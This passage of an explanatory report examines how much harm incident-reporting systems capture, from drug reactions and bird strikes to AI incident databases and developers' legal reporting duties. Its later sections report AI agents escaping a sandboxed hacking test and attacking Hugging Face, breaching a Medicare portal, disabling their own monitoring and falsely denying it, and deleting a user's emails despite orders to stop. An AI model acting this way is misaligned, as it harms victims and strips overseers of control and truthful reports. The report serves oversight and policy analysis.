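| All other drugs | 50 | 4,950 |

For the new drug there is one report of liver injury for every nine reports of anything else. For other drugs there is one for every 99. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the reporting odds ratio:

(10 / 90) / (50 / 4,950) = 11

Suppose that doctors reported 5% of all reactions. The true numbers would be 200 and 1,800 for the new drug, and 1,000 and 99,000 for the others. Their odds ratio is also 11, because the 5% appears in all four cells and cancels out. Severe underreporting can therefore leave the ratio undistorted, although smaller numbers make it less precise.

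The capture rate can vary in some ways without changing the ratio. If doctors are three times as likely to report liver injury as other reactions, whatever the drug, both numbers in the first column triple and the ratio is still 11. If they are twice as likely to report any reaction to a new drug, both numbers in the first row double and the ratio still doesn't change.

The ratio does change when doctors report one particular pairing of drug and reaction at a different rate. If a warning has made them report 15% of liver injuries on the new drug, but still 5% of everything else, the first cell contains 30 reports and the ratio rises to 33. If they blame those injuries on alcohol and report only 1% of them, the cell contains two reports and the ratio drops to 2.2. Doctors probably underreported heart attacks on rofecoxib in this selective way, since they had little reason to suspect a painkiller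 when an elderly patient had a heart attack.

The ratio also depends on what else people report about the drug. If the new drug had caused half as many other reactions, with 45 reports of them instead of 90, the ratio for liver injury would have been 22, even though the drug caused no more liver injuries. A high ratio is thus a reason to investigate a drug, but a poor way to rank drugs by danger.

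### When publicity raises the count

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by greater attention rather than greater harm. If a product causes 1,000 injuries a year and a news story raises the share reported from 10% to 25%, reports rise from 100 to 250 while injuries stay the same. RotaShield is an unusually clear example because most of the reports arrived after doctors had stopped giving the vaccine.

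A regulator's own warning can increase the number of reports. The announcement about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was partly meant to make doctors recognise a clot they might have missed, so a rise in reports afterwards would have been a sign that it had worked. A rise after a warning therefore cannot confirm that the warning was right.

When reports rise, two checks help to tell whether harm has increased or only attention has. The first is to sort reports by the date of the injury instead of the date of the report, which exposes old cases that people have only just sent in. This does not remove the effect of attention entirely, because people also become more willing to report new cases. The second is to look separately at events so serious that most people would have reported them anyway. If reporting has improved but the hazard has not grown, reports of minor events should rise much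 faster than reports of serious ones.

### Bird strikes

The second check works well on US records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, nearly all of which involve birds. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has collected reports of these strikes since 1965. Reporting is voluntary for pilots, airlines and airports, but since 2012 air traffic control staff have had to report the bird strikes they know about. Researchers have measured the reporting system's capture rate several times, which is unusual for a system of this kind.

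| Period | Strikes covered | Share in the FAA's database |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the 1990s | Strikes in the records of three airlines and three airports | About 20% |
| 1990–94 | Birds sucked into engines, from one engine maker's records | 43% |
| 2004–08 | Birds sucked into engines, from the same company's records | 83% |
| 2004–08 | All strikes at passenger airports | 39% |
| 2004–08 | All strikes in civil aviation | 42% |
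| 2009–13 | All strikes in civil aviation | 47% |
| 2009–13 | Strikes on commercial aircraft at passenger airports | 91% |
| 2009–13 | Damaging strikes on commercial aircraft at passenger airports | 93% |

The first four figures come from Dolbeer (2009), *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*. The engine maker's records are the strongest evidence because Dolbeer could check each case against the FAA's database. He found 128 of the 299 cases from the early 1990s in the database, and 247 of the 297 from 2004–08. But a bird in an engine is hard to overlook, so the database probably captures a larger share of these strikes than of most others.

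Dolbeer reached the 39% by a bolder argument. At 27 airports where a wildlife biologist had overseen an established programme for at least five years, people reported 29.23 strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings. At the other passenger airports, the rate was about 7. He assumed that the 27 airports reported every strike and that the true rate was the same everywhere. On those assumptions, the average reported rate of 11.29 was 39% of the true rate.

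Both assumptions are doubtful. The true capture rate was below 39% if the 27 airports missed some strikes, and above 39% if they had hired biologists because they had more birds. There is some sign that they did have more birds. They also had 3.6 times as many damaging strikes per flight as other airports in the same states, and it seems unlikely that the other airports overlooked that many damaged aircraft.

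AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase* gives the 47% for 2009–13, up from 42% in the previous five years. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) gives the 91% and 93%, which exclude private and business flying, where reporting is much worse. If both sets of figures are right, most strikes outside commercial aviation must have gone unreported.

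A rising capture rate makes the raw trend misleading. According to the FAA's *Wildlife Strike Report* (2022), reported strikes rose 130% between 2000 and 2015, from 6,000 to 13,795, while strikes that damaged the aircraft fell 19%, from 762 to 616. In *The National Wildlife Strike Database*, Dolbeer, Begier and Weller (2018) argue that airports had simply become better at reporting strikes that did no damage, and note that some news outlets took the growing total to mean that the problem was getting worse.

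Later data mostly support them. At passenger airports, the FAA found that reported strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings more than tripled between 2000 and 2024, from 12.70 to 41.29, while the rate of damaging strikes hardly changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. Over the same period, the average weight of the birds in the reports fell from 0.76 kg to 0.27 kg, as one would expect if people had begun to report sparrows and swallows as well as geese. Better identification may explain some of that fall, because the average includes only birds identified by species, and small remains often need laboratory analysis to identify.

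Damaging strikes give a better trend because people were more likely to report them. In 1990–2008, passenger airports reported 23 times as many strikes per flight as general aviation airports, which serve private and business flying, but only five times as many damaging strikes per flight. Some of the difference may reflect the aircraft that use each type of airport, but Dolbeer concludes that general aviation airports were reporting damaging strikes and leaving out much of the rest. Better reporting can also add little to later counts of damaging strikes, because their capture rate is already near 93%.

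If researchers have measured the capture rate at the start and end of a period, they can correct the trend for changes in reporting. The reported strike rate at passenger airports was about 3.2 times as high in 2004–08 as in 1990–94. If the capture rate rose from 20% to 39%, better reporting accounts for a factor of almost two, and the true rate grew by a factor of about 1.6. Both capture rates are rough, so the correction shows only that better reporting could explain much, but not all, of the increase.

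Dolbeer judged in 2009 that a 39% capture rate was adequate for following national trends and recommended against making reporting mandatory. He repeated that advice in a later study, according to AIN's *Wildlife Strike Reports Continue Increase* (2015). The evidence supports him for damaging strikes on commercial aircraft. He was less satisfied with data on individual airports and airlines, some of which reported very little.

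### Comparing hospitals, airports and airlines

Comparisons between organisations fail if some report more readily than others. Suppose one hospital harms 1,000 patients and its staff report 5% of the cases, while another harms 800 and its staff report 10%. The hospital that harmed fewer patients would have more reports, 80 compared with 50.

English regulators have used hospitals' reporting rates to judge their safety. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) tested whether the rates are suitable for this. NHS trusts, which run England's public hospitals, report incidents to a national database. For 2011, the researchers compared each trust's reports per 100 admissions with other information about the trust. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures ranked the trusts in exactly the same order, −1 would mean exactly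 the opposite order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Compared with the reporting rate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were | −0.01 |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 |
| Staff had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 |
| Staff had reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 |
| Staff said the trust encouraged reporting | 0.26 |
| Staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

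Chance could easily explain the first three correlations but is less likely to explain the other three. Trusts had more reports where staff felt encouraged to report and fewer where staff feared punishment. The number of incidents staff had seen made no clear difference. Howell and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety. They also cite earlier research in which the national database contained only 5% of the harmful errors reviewers found in patients' notes.

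The study cannot prove that the rates contain no information about safety. Adjusted death rates are a poor measure of safety, since other research has found them only weakly related to avoidable deaths. The links with reporting culture are weak too, and even the strongest correlation, 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation between trusts. But to rank hospitals by their reports, a regulator would need evidence that their capture rates were similar, and there was none. The UK Statistics Authority (2015) found that NHS England, which was responsible for the figures, did not know enough about their completeness and accuracy to describe their quality to users.

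The FAA encourages airports to file many wildlife strike reports, and since 2014 it has given an annual award for outstanding reporting. LaGuardia in New York was one of the 2015 winners. When the FAA compares airports, it uses only strikes that damaged the aircraft or disrupted the flight. Dolbeer and colleagues explain that some airports diligently record every strike with a small bird, and that ten strikes with swallows are far less serious than ten with Canada geese.

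Restricting the comparison to serious events does not guarantee equal capture rates. Among the 13 largest airlines in 2004–08, Dolbeer found that reported strikes ranged from about 6 to 60 per 100,000 take-offs and landings. The rate for damaging strikes varied about as much, from 0.27 to 2.54. Some airlines may fly to places with more large birds, or may have left even damaging strikes out of their reports. Checking each airline's reports against its repair records would help show which.

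## How much AI harm do public incident databases capture?

Nobody appears to have produced a defensible estimate of the share of AI incidents that public databases capture. The best-known databases are the AI Incident Database, which relies on contributors and editors, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both draw mainly on news stories, so their counts depend on what journalists hear about and choose to publish. Researchers' comparisons with several other kinds of evidence suggest that the databases miss most harm, but do not establish how much.

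### Two databases built from news

According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant started with links that two earlier collectors had gathered, used them to choose search terms, and read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. The page advises users to treat the contents as "public incidents" rather than as all incidents known to the industry.

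Contributors now send in links, mostly to news articles, and human editors decide which describe an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the database had 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most people had submitted only one report, while a handful, mainly current or former editors, had submitted hundreds. The number of incidents added in a given month may therefore depend partly on how much time a few people had.

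The OECD's monitor is largely automated. A news-tracking service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort these into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. In 2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

The monitor has more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but some are duplicates. Its software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat a later article about the same event as a new incident. If a newspaper covers a death in March, the resulting lawsuit in June and the settlement the following January, one death can become three entries. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends rather than single events.

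A database can count some incidents several times and still miss most harm, because it duplicates only events that reached the news. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 injuries, journalists cover ten of them, and each of the ten becomes three entries. The database then has 30 entries but captures 1% of the injuries, not 3%.

Many incidents also enter the databases late. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the two databases with a third, AIAAIC, and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. For incidents where they knew both the date the harm began and the date a database listed it under, the median gap was 117 days, and a quarter had gaps of more than 485 days. A count for the most recent year is therefore likely to rise.

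### Which harms reach the databases

Acute, dramatic harm is the most likely to pass the six filters described earlier. Mengesha and colleagues add that harm is more likely to be recorded if it obviously involves AI and the victim speaks English and is willing to talk to the press. Their examples are a fatal crash of a self-driving car and a chatbot whose shocking answer spreads online. Cases of biased algorithms are less likely to appear, and often appear only because someone sued.

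A hypothetical case at the other extreme is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. The people refused loans may never learn that a model was involved, and none of them can afford to sue. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern. The detection and attribution filters keep this harm out of incident databases.

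Harm can also be too common to be news. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, which they think are now widespread enough to measure with population surveys. Crimes are also hard to count as AI incidents because attackers don't announce which tools they used. Verizon recorded 1,300 confirmed data breaches at financial and insurance firms in the year to October 2025, but no available source shows how many involved AI. For the same period, the AI Incident Database had two entries about AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms.

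The choice of database can greatly change how large a problem appears. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143, AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. The researchers removed duplicates before making these counts, so the figures do not show how much the three sources overlapped.

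### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to look beyond news reports of AI harm. They considered conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot had encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2024 and in 2025.

A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matches for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were about individuals who had killed or harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three were broader accounts, including a warning from the American Psychological Association. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed broader accounts and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three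 for 2025.

They then estimated the number of conversations from usage figures, relying heavily on data from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

| Step | Figure used | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT worldwide | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 | Steady growth between known dates |
| Share of them in the US | About 18% | The share did not change |
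| Users of all chatbots | Divide by ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60% | Web traffic is a fair guide to users |
| Users with a relevant conversation in a given week | 0.15% | OpenAI's figure from October 2025 applies to both years and to every chatbot |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's test results for its own models apply to real conversations with every chatbot |

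For January 2024, 18% of 140 million gives about 25 million American ChatGPT users, and dividing by 0.75 gives about 34 million American users of any chatbot. If 0.15% of them had a relevant conversation each week, that makes about 51,000 conversations a week, of which 60%, or about 31,000, had an undesired response. Adding up the months gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which about 2.4 million had an undesired response. For 2025, the totals are about 12 million and 4 million.

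The assumption about undesired responses is probably the weakest. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the models may do better in ordinary ones, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates could also be too low, because the 0.15% includes only people who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and some of them may have had more than one such conversation in a week. ChatGPT may also differ from the companion chatbots that are popular with teenagers, and most of the well-known cases involve teenagers.

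Dividing the 12 database matches by the 4 million undesired responses does not show that 99.9997% of the harm in 2025 went unreported, because it compares news stories with model responses. Most of the responses presumably injured nobody, and half of the stories were not about an individual victim. To estimate the share of injuries that the database captured, researchers would have to know how often an undesired response leads to self-harm that would not otherwise have happened. If the rate were one in 10,000, there would have been 400 injuries in 2025, and the six individual cases in the database would be 1.5% of them. If it were one in 500,000, there would have been eight injuries, and the database would have captured 75% of them. Mengesha and colleagues have no data to show which rate is closer to the truth.

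### More reports, less harm per use

In these estimates, undesired responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while relevant conversations tripled, so the number of undesired responses per conversation fell to about 57% of its 2024 level. Over the same period, matches in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold. Someone who followed only the database would correctly conclude that total harm had grown, but might wrongly infer that each conversation had become more dangerous.

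Comparing whole years hides a later improvement. In December 2025 there were about 243 million American users a week, seven times as many as in January 2024, but only 8% of relevant conversations had an undesired response. That gives about 29,000 undesired responses a week, slightly fewer than at the start of 2024.

The estimated fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. The number of conversations appears in both the harm estimate and the exposure estimate, so errors in it largely cancel out, but errors in the undesired share do not. After allowing for rough margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had grown. They treated the remaining 32% as too uncertain to classify.

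Self-driving cars show the same pattern with better data, because US companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. They extrapolated part of the mileage from company announcements, and some crashes may have more than one report.

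*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, attempts a similar comparison for advanced AI in general. Its index of incidents draws on the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts. Between 2023 and 2025, this index rose to 3.8 times its starting level while an index of usage rose to 19 times its own, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The result held in 44 of 45 recalculations that left out one or two of the data sources.

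A falling capture rate could produce the same result. If the share of incidents that entered the index had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, harm per use would not have changed. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database is missing a growing share of incidents because journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. They don't think the drop in coverage explains the whole decline, but they won't estimate an absolute incident rate from these data.

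### Posts, complaints and company filings

Harm that never becomes news may still be described on social media. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for signs of AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a system's users or developers did not intend. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring instructions. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 3.4 million posts with a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A language model discarded all but 183,420, and a more capable one scored those that remained from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

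Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the AI Incident Database systematically under-represents incidents such as one in which an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop, and another in which a coding agent destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work. A search of one website over five months found 698 incidents, almost half as many as the database had accumulated in total, although many were minor and might not meet the database's definition of harm.

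The 698 incidents are not a reliable reference standard either. About three quarters of them had the lowest qualifying score, and a screenshot can be faked. The search also missed behaviour that users did not notice or did not post about on X. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But more people may have been using AI agents, or users may have become better at documenting what went wrong, and the study cannot separate these from a change in how the systems behave.

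The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI. The AI Incident Database had 21 entries for deepfake investment scams that year. The units differ again, because one entry can describe a whole campaign. Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated that the 21 entries involved between 23 and 970,166 victims. The FBI complaints are incomplete too. Older American surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints.

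Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies' filings to the US securities regulator would fill some of the gaps. Companies that sell shares to the public in the US must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers found 1,901 incidents in which a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after. In half of them, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%).

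| Type of incident | Share whose risk type the company disclosed by its next filing |
|---|---|
| System failures, errors and attacks on AI systems | 67% |
| Damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 2% |
| All matched incidents | 50% |

These shares are generous to companies, because a sentence as vague as "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count as disclosure. The share of incidents whose type of risk the filings didn't mention fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, mostly because, after the release of ChatGPT, companies added general warnings about AI, which don't record individual incidents.

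The study cannot measure how much the databases miss, because it starts from incidents they already contain. It would miss any harm that no journalist or company mentioned. Three quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the regulator. OpenAI was not registered, although it was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

### AI in medical devices

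Medical devices that use AI come under the reporting rules described earlier, so a regulator has data on them that does not depend on the news. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked for reports in the FDA's MAUDE database about 823 such devices and found 943, covering 2010 to 2023. Two product types accounted for 594 of them, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. (The study also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but its own breakdown gives the top four product types only 82%.)

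A few makers may have had most of the problems, or they may have been more diligent about reporting. Babic and colleagues can't tell which, partly because nobody knows how often hospitals and patients used each device. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. Only two reports described a death, and nothing indicated that the device had contributed to either.

The reporting form itself may cause some harm to go unreported. It covers deaths, injuries and malfunctions, which suits a pump that stops working. But an AI program that reads scans can work as designed and still miss more tumours in one group of patients than another, or become less accurate when a hospital's patients change. A doctor who sees one missed tumour can't recognise the pattern from that case, and so has no malfunction to report.

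Recalls provide a rough test of how complete the reports are. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and checked whether each appeared in MAUDE or in safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Of these, recalled |
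|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |
| Total | 903 | 43 |

Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices, or 33%, had a report in MAUDE, and 22 appeared in neither source. The 33% isn't the share of harmful events that MAUDE captured, because a company may recall a device for a fault it found before any patient was affected, and a device with one report counts the same as a device with 300. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, similarly found that manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of them, while only 5.2% had any reported harm. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice.

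The two sources in the table also allow a rough capture-recapture estimate of how many problem devices appear in neither. Multiplying the 36 devices found only in MAUDE by the 25 found only in European notices, then dividing by the 16 found in both, gives about 56. MAUDE would then include 52 of 133 problem devices, or 39%. The estimate of 56 is shaky. It is inflated because a device sold only in the US could never appear in a European notice, and lowered because a serious fault is likely to appear in both sources. The calculation also covers devices with a known problem, so it gives no capture rate for individual events.

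### Why comparing the databases would not settle it

No one seems to have published the same calculation for the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. The result would be misleading anyway, because both databases depend on largely the same news coverage.

Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 harmful events and 300 of them reach the news. Two databases draw only on news reports. One includes 180 of the 300 events, the other includes 210, and 126 are in both. The standard capture-recapture formula estimates the total number of events as 180 × 210 / 126 = 300, so the first database appears to have captured 60% of all events when it actually captured 1.8%. The formula correctly estimates the number of events in the news, but it leaves out the other 9,700 because they could not have appeared in either database.

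Combining more databases does not help if they share sources. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a merged collection of aviation accident records, is an extreme example. The researchers had planned to estimate how many accidents it was missing by comparing it with two worldwide lists, but dropped this plan because the corpus already included both. They point out that no statistical adjustment for dependence can make a list independent of a collection that contains it.

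A list compiled from sources other than news reports can also miss cases that never became public. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, has documented ten wrongful arrests through 2024 that followed a mistaken match by facial recognition software. Mengesha and colleagues also found such arrests in the AI Incident Database. But both records include only cases that led to a lawsuit or press coverage, so neither can show how many people were arrested and released without ever learning that software had identified them.

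An overall capture rate would also need an agreed definition of an incident, because the databases may have captured nearly all deaths in self-driving cars but have captured almost none of the bad answers from chatbots. Researchers could make more progress by studying one kind of harm at a time and checking the databases against sources that do not depend on publicity, such as coroners' records, surveys of users or samples of conversations.

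## Do AI developers' own reports fill the gap?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can look for incidents in records of what their models did, without waiting for a journalist to hear of one. California and the European Union require them to report some incidents, and OpenAI also publishes some voluntarily. These reports describe cases that might never have become news. But no law clearly required developers to report any of the best-known incidents of 2026, and if the figures in a California lawsuit are right, OpenAI had published at most about a third of the incidents it knew of.

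### What developers must report

According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI system has escaped their control. The existing reporting duties come from three states and the EU.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Reportable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | "Critical safety incident" |
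| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | "Serious incident" |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | State authorities | 72 hours | Essentially the same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | State authorities | 72 hours | Essentially the same as California |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

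- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

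Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An autonomous cyberattack that costs its victim $10 million and injures nobody is therefore out of scope unless it meets the fourth definition.

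The first three kinds require harm that has already happened. The fourth covers near misses, but only those that involve deception. The American rules for medical devices, by contrast, cover dangerous malfunctions even when they injure nobody.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both deadlines start when an incident is discovered, as they do for medical devices, so they never start for an incident that nobody notices. The 15-day duty applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

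The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Many developers, including OpenAI, have also signed a code of practice that sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm within 15.

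### The agent incidents of 2026

AI agents are systems that use an AI model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

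By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, as the state notes in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It published a technical report on 26 August and let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out its own investigation.

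In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI must therefore have discovered the breach in about August, roughly two months after it happened.

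Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

In a fourth, less harmful case, OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks.

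| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | First notice to the victim or a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, which told OpenAI days later | The victim already knew; OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office | 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare | June 2026 | OpenAI, in about August | September, to the Australian government | By 23 September |
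| Gemini | During an outside laboratory's test | – | – | Nearly two months later, after a newspaper's enquiry |
| German wiki | Before September 2026 | OpenAI knew weeks before outsiders published | – | 4 September, by outside researchers |

The table probably over-represents incidents that outsiders could see. Hugging Face had its own security staff, and the wiki kept a public history of every edit. An agent that misbehaved entirely within its developer's systems would leave traces only in the developer's logs.

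### Did any law require a report?

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California did not think the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's reporting threshold. The reason is clear for the first three kinds of incident, since the attack injured nobody and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

Whether the incident fits the fourth kind is more debatable. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke an escape. But OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited technical flaws without deceiving anyone at the company, or that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides an incident doesn't qualify, the state may never hear of it.

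A later case fits the fourth definition better. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, adds that the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. This happened in ordinary work and involved at least one false statement, but whether it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" is again a matter of judgement. SB 53 reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

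Reporting duties in Europe are no clearer. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. That inquiry was apparently still informal on 4 December, when Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, another frontier developer, as soon as that month. Yet Fischer and Presta doubt that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack at all, because it caused none of the harms in the definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The code of practice supports the same reading, although OpenAI said after the wiki incident that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer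 didn't intend.

The Medicare breach and the Gemini intrusions do not appear to have clearly met any of these definitions either. The New York and Illinois laws would not have changed this, because they shorten the deadline without widening the definition.

The number of reports submitted under SB 53 doesn't appear to be public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where developers and members of the public submit them, gives no count. The law requires an anonymized annual summary, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. If it contains few incidents or none, there may have been little to report, or developers may have missed incidents or decided that the ones they detected didn't qualify.

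State officials evidently consider the present rule too narrow. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, includes a recommendation to expand incident reporting. The recommendations are not yet law, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

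### The case for narrow definitions and for waiting

A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable. Models often misbehave during training and testing, usually with trivial results. In one case that OpenAI published, a model uploaded an image to a public file-hosting service to run an image search. If developers had to report every such event within 15 days, a small state office could end up with a backlog like the FDA's 48,900 malfunction reports, which would make the important cases harder to find. The California Legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

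This argument supports leaving out trivial events, but the Hugging Face attack was not trivial. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Not all developers defend the present definition, either. In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be amended "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

The case for finishing an investigation before disclosing anything is that first accounts are often wrong, and that publishing details of an unfixed security flaw can help others exploit it. The Legislature accepted a version of this argument when it made incident reports confidential, reasoning that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response.

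These are good reasons to delay publication, but much weaker reasons to delay telling the victim, who may need to fix the vulnerability, or a regulator who will keep the report confidential. SB 53 already lets developers correct early mistakes by amending their first report. OpenAI conceded much of this after the Medicare breach, when it apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish.

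### OpenAI's voluntary disclosures

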